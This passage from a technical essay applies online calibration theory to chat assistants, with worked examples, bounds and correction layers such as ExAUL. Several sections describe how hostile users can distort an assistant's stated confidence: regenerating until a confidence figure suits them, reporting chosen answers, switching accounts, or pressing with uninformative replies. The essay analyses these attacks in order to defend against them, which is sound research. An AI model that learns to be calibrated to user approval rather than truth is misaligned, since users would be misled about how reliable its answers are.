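A chat assistant is usually a fixed model, and its developers seldom learn which of its answers were right. The forecaster in the theorems has an easier job, because she sees the outcome after every forecast and can use it to correct the next. The table compares the two, but its right-hand column is an inference, since the theorems concern forecasters in general and not chat.

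| What the theorems assume | Does a deployed assistant meet it? |
|---|---|
| The forecaster learns each outcome before the next forecast | Sometimes. Tests soon show whether code works, but nobody checks most factual answers |
| There are many rounds | Yes across all users, but rarely within one conversation |
| The forecaster keeps a running record of her errors | The model itself doesn't, but separate software around it can |
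| The adversary can't see the random draw before the outcome is settled | Yes for facts that are already settled. No if the user controls the outcome or can pick among several draws |
| Someone lists the groups in advance | Possible for topics and languages, but not for every wording a user might invent |

### Regenerating until the answer suits

The theorems hold even if the adversary knows the probability of each possible forecast. A user who regenerates an answer fifty times to estimate those probabilities therefore gains nothing, as long as the answer scored for calibration is a new one. Calibration suffers when the user chooses which of the generated answers to score, which they can do without any influence over the facts.

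Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and an assistant gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. It gives the same answer each time it attempts a question, but its stated confidence varies. It states 80% in three-quarters of its attempts at easy questions and a quarter of its attempts at hard ones, and 60% in all other attempts. A user who accepts the first attempt gets calibrated forecasts, because answers given with 80% confidence are right 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of the time, and the same calculation gives 60% for the rest. A user who regenerates until the assistant states 80% will see that figure on every question, but only 70% of the answers will be right.

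The assistant could store its first draw and repeat it on request, but a user could get a new draw by rewording the question.

### Answers nobody checks

No theorem covers an answer that nobody checks. If users report on a tenth of the answers, the assistant could be perfectly calibrated on that tenth and wrong about everything else. A hostile user can also decide which answers to report.

Developers can prevent this by choosing at random which answers experts check, so that users have no say in the selection. If experts check 5% of 100,000 answers given at 80% confidence, the share they find correct will typically be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true share.

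Users' ratings are easier to collect, but a thumbs-up is only a signal of the outcome. Game theorists call learning from such signals partial monitoring. *Internal Regret with Partial Monitoring. Calibration-Based Optimal Algorithms* (2011) shows that the best guarantee for a player's average regret over $n$ rounds then shrinks more slowly, like $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. For a million rounds, with constants set to one, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001. *Calibration and Internal no-Regret with Partial Monitoring* (2010) treats this kind of regret as calibration to the signals. By inference, an assistant that learns only from ratings can become calibrated about what users will approve of without being calibrated about what is true.

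Late outcomes do less harm than missing ones. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, 2013) found that delay multiplies a learner's regret when an adversary chooses the data, but only adds to it when the data are random. Farina and Perdomo prove that multicalibration error still grows more slowly than T, the number of rounds, if the total delay grows more slowly than T². If each of a million outcomes arrives 1,000 rounds late, the total delay is a billion, far below T², which is a trillion. If all the outcomes arrive only at the end, the total delay is about T²/2 and the guarantee no longer holds.

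### A layer around a fixed model

When outcomes do arrive, developers can use separate software to correct the model's output without changing the model. Online conformal prediction, for example, replaces a single answer with a list of candidates and is designed to make a chosen share of the lists contain the right answer. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, Yang, Kim and Park (2026) trace it to a 2021 method by Gibbs and Candès that makes no assumptions about the data.

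A simple version works like this. The model gives every candidate answer a score between 0 and 1, and the layer lists all candidates that score at least θ. Suppose 10% of the lists may miss the right answer. After each question, the layer updates the threshold:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.1 \times (0.1 - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here *miss* is 1 if the list left out the right answer and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the threshold θ by 0.09, which makes later lists longer, and a hit raises it by 0.01. If θ starts at 0.50, one miss takes it to 0.41, and nine hits bring it back to 0.50.

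The guarantee follows from the fact that the threshold can't drift far. Once it falls to 0 or below, the list contains every candidate, so the next question is a hit and the threshold rises. Once it exceeds 1, the list is empty, so the next question is a miss and it falls. It therefore always stays between −0.09 and 1.01, a range of 1.1. Adding up the updates over T questions gives

$$\big|\,\text{misses} - 0.1\,T\,\big| \;\le\; \frac{1.1}{0.1} = 11.$$

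After 10,000 questions, the number of misses will be between 989 and 1,011 for every possible sequence of questions and answers, even if the user knows the threshold. The layer resembles a forecaster who always says 90% and adjusts the answers until they are right about 90% of the time.

The lists may still be useless, because a layer that lists every possible answer nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time meets the target exactly. Yang and colleagues therefore also penalise long lists, and they assume that the layer is given the right answer only if it was on the list. If the list contained the answer, every longer list would have too, and if it didn't, every shorter list would also have missed. They prove that the miss rate exceeds the target by at most the layer's average regret plus a term that vanishes as T grows.

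Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, built a similar layer for language models, ExAUL. It either passes on the model's answer or replaces it with "I don't know", and learns only from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. ExAUL scores each answer by its agreement with five other samples from the model. If an answer scores 0.7 and ExAUL passes it on, the user's rating applies to every threshold up to 0.7, because the same answer would have passed at each of them. With 1,000 possible thresholds, using the rating this way lowers the guaranteed limit on regret by a factor of about 30 compared with learning about one threshold at a time.

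ExAUL guarantees with 95% probability that the number of wrong answers beyond the permitted share, divided by the number of questions, is at most about 0.11 after 15,000 questions and 0.013 after a million. It did better than that in a test against a simulated user who watched its decisions and chose questions to defeat it, keeping the error rate among its answers below the 20% target over 15,000 rounds. The user started with only hard questions, but the layer declined most of them. The user then mixed in questions that the model got wrong with high confidence and others that it got right with low confidence.

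The ratings in these experiments came from another language model that could see the correct answers. A real user can give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer, so with real users the guarantee limits the share of thumbs-downs, not the share of errors.

An assistant that states percentages needs a layer to correct them, and *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) gives a general method for building one. Each round, the layer picks a forecast whose error, to a first approximation, can't add to the errors already recorded, whatever the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, this is the balancing rule that Kakade and Foster's forecaster used to arrive at 46%. If the layer records errors at 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100%, the average errors at these eleven points add up to at most 0.033 after 10,000 answers, even if the user reads every forecast before choosing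 the outcome. The same method can keep the forecasts nearly as accurate as the original model's.

This guarantee doesn't cover the expected calibration error that most studies of language models report, because a tiny change in a forecast can move it into another bin. Marx and Kuleshov suggest letting forecasts near a boundary count partly towards both bins. For harder kinds of forecast, they use an approximate search that may miss the right forecast. In tests on wind power and sunspots, this version reduced calibration error by 13% to 92%, but it has no strict guarantee.

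### One hostile round in a hundred

Most users aren't trying to defeat the assistant, so a bound that assumes every round is hostile is too pessimistic. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, measure how far the data depart from the easy case in which every event has the same probability. If $q_t$ is the true chance of the event in round t, the deviation is

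$$C = \min_{q} \sum_{t=1}^{T} |q_t - q|.$$

Their forecaster has a calibration error of order

$$\sqrt{T} + (TC)^{1/3},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and doesn't need to know C in advance.

Suppose an assistant makes a million forecasts. In ordinary rounds the event has a 70% chance of happening, but hostile users make sure that it never does. Each hostile round then adds 0.7 to C. With constants and logarithms set to one, the bound is:

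| Hostile rounds | C | Calibration error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01% | 70 | 1,412 | 0.0014 |
| 1% | 7,000 | 2,913 | 0.0029 |
| 10% | 70,000 | 5,121 | 0.0051 |

With 1% hostile rounds, the bound is less than a third of the 10,000 that the $T^{2/3}$ rate for fully hostile data gives.

Ordinary users can also produce a large C by asking about different things. With the earlier even mix of history and medicine questions (95% and 65% right), C is 150,000 even with no hostile users. Huang and colleagues' version for multicalibration avoids this problem. In that version, changes in the true probability do little harm if the forecaster can predict them from the question and the listed groups can express them, as a group for medicine questions does here.

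Their algorithm starts with one interval from 0 to 100% and splits an interval only after using it often. After n forecasts in an interval of width w, rounding adds an error of about wn and chance adds about √n. These are equal when n is 1/w², so an interval an eighth wide splits after about 64 uses, ignoring a logarithmic factor. On easy data, the forecaster keeps using a few intervals near the true probability, where errors can cancel. Hostile data make her use more intervals, but her error never exceeds order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

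Without groups, the same algorithm also achieves an error of order $\sqrt{JT}$ if the data consist of J stretches with a constant probability in each. This bound is better than the one based on C when there is a single lasting change. For example, if the chance of the event jumps from 20% to 80% halfway through a million rounds, J is 2 and the bound is about 1,400, while the bound based on C is about 7,700. The bound based on C is better when hostile rounds are scattered among ordinary ones, because every switch between hostile and ordinary rounds starts a new stretch.

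### Averages over all users

A forecaster can have a low error over all users and still fail completely against some of them. In the example with 1% hostile rounds, the event happens in 69.3% of all rounds. A forecaster who says 69.3% every time is almost perfectly calibrated overall, even though the event never happens in the 10,000 hostile rounds.

Lee and colleagues saw a milder case with ExAUL. They mixed questions from TriviaQA with harder ones from NQ, and set a target error rate of 10%. When 40% of the questions came from NQ, the error rate with GPT-5.4 was 8.7%. But across their mixtures, the rate was about 16% to 21% on NQ and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA. Someone who asked only NQ questions would have received far more wrong answers than the target allowed.

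The obvious remedy, making every user a group, gives no useful guarantee to a user who has received 1,000 answers. A million groups multiply the best multicalibration bound by only about 3.7, but the bound for a million forecasts is then about 37,000.

A separate record for each user gives more protection. With Almost-One-Step-Ahead, the calibration distance for each user is at most 64 after 1,000 answers, or 0.064 per answer. After 30 answers the bound is 12, or 0.4 per answer, which is nearly useless. This suggests that a hostile user can stay in that early stretch by opening a new account whenever the assistant has learned enough to correct itself.

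### Talking until both sides agree

The guarantees so far treat a conversation as a series of separate forecasts. Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth studied the back-and-forth itself in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*. In their main example, a model and a doctor have different information about a patient. The model gives a probability of illness, the doctor replies with their own, and they continue until their numbers differ by less than a tolerance ε. Then both receive the outcome and move on to the next patient.

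Each party has to be conversation-calibrated. For the doctor, this means that at every stage of the conversation, her replies must be calibrated within each group of cases where the model's last number was about the same. Suppose the model estimates a 60% chance of illness and she replies with 80%. Among all the patients for whom this happens at the same stage, about 80% must turn out to be ill. The model's estimates have to meet the same condition, with cases grouped by the doctor's last number. Neither party has to take the whole conversation into account, as a perfect Bayesian would.

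If both meet the condition closely enough, they agree on all but a share δ of the cases within

$$K \le \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 \delta}$$

messages. The proof tracks the squared error. In the example, the doctor's correction from 60% to 80% lowers it by 0.2² = 0.04 per patient. In general, each message that leaves the parties at least ε apart improves on the previous one by at least ε² per case. If this happens in at least a share δ of the cases, the average over all cases falls by ε²δ. Since that average can't start above 1, it can fall only 1/(ε²δ) times. The extra factor of 2 allows for imperfect calibration.

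The guarantee is too weak to be practical at ordinary tolerances. Bringing the parties within ten percentage points of each other in 90% of cases could take up to 2,000 messages and, with constants set to one, would require about a billion past cases.

A model can meet its half of the condition against anyone by running a separate copy of Almost-One-Step-Ahead for each stage of the conversation and each range of the other party's last number. This also guarantees that the model's reply is about as accurate as the number it replies to, or better.

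A hostile party can still prevent agreement by always naming a number far from the model's. It can also make the model less accurate, because the model's later replies depend only on the stage, the other party's last number and past outcomes, and not on the model's own information about the case. Suppose the model starts by giving half the patients a 90% chance of being ill and the rest a 10% chance, and these rates are correct. A hostile user always answers 50%, which carries no information. Half the patients in the model's record for that answer are ill, so the model's next reply will be close to 50%. The two agree after three messages, and the model is still calibrated, but its average squared error has risen from 0.09 to 0.25.

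The model could protect itself by also keeping its later replies calibrated within each range of its own first forecast. It would then learn that a patient it first put at 90% is still 90% likely to be ill after the user has said 50%. With ten ranges for each number, it would need 100 records at each stage instead of ten.

### Guarantees against the four powers

The last table matches each of an interlocutor's powers with the strongest available guarantee for the assistant's stated confidence. Applying these theorems to an assistant is again an inference. Every row assumes a layer that keeps a record and receives the outcomes.

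| Power | Strongest guarantee over T forecasts | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding the outcome | Calibration error of order $T^{0.663}$, or $T^{2/3}$ with Foster's simple rule | The user can't see the random draw first |
| Reading the forecast first | Calibration distance of at most $2\sqrt{T}+1$ | None |
| Choosing the questions | Multicalibration error of order $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log \lvert G\rvert}$, apart from logarithms of T | The user can't see the draw first, and the groups cover the user's choice of questions |
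| Choosing the evidence and pressure | The same bounds as above | The groups cover the kind of evidence or pressure, if calibration has to hold within it |

The last row holds because the theorems place no limits on what the forecaster reads before she forecasts. The layer treats a misleading document or an angry reply as part of the question. If answers given under pressure are tracked separately, the layer will learn how often they are right, but the user will still get the wrong answers.
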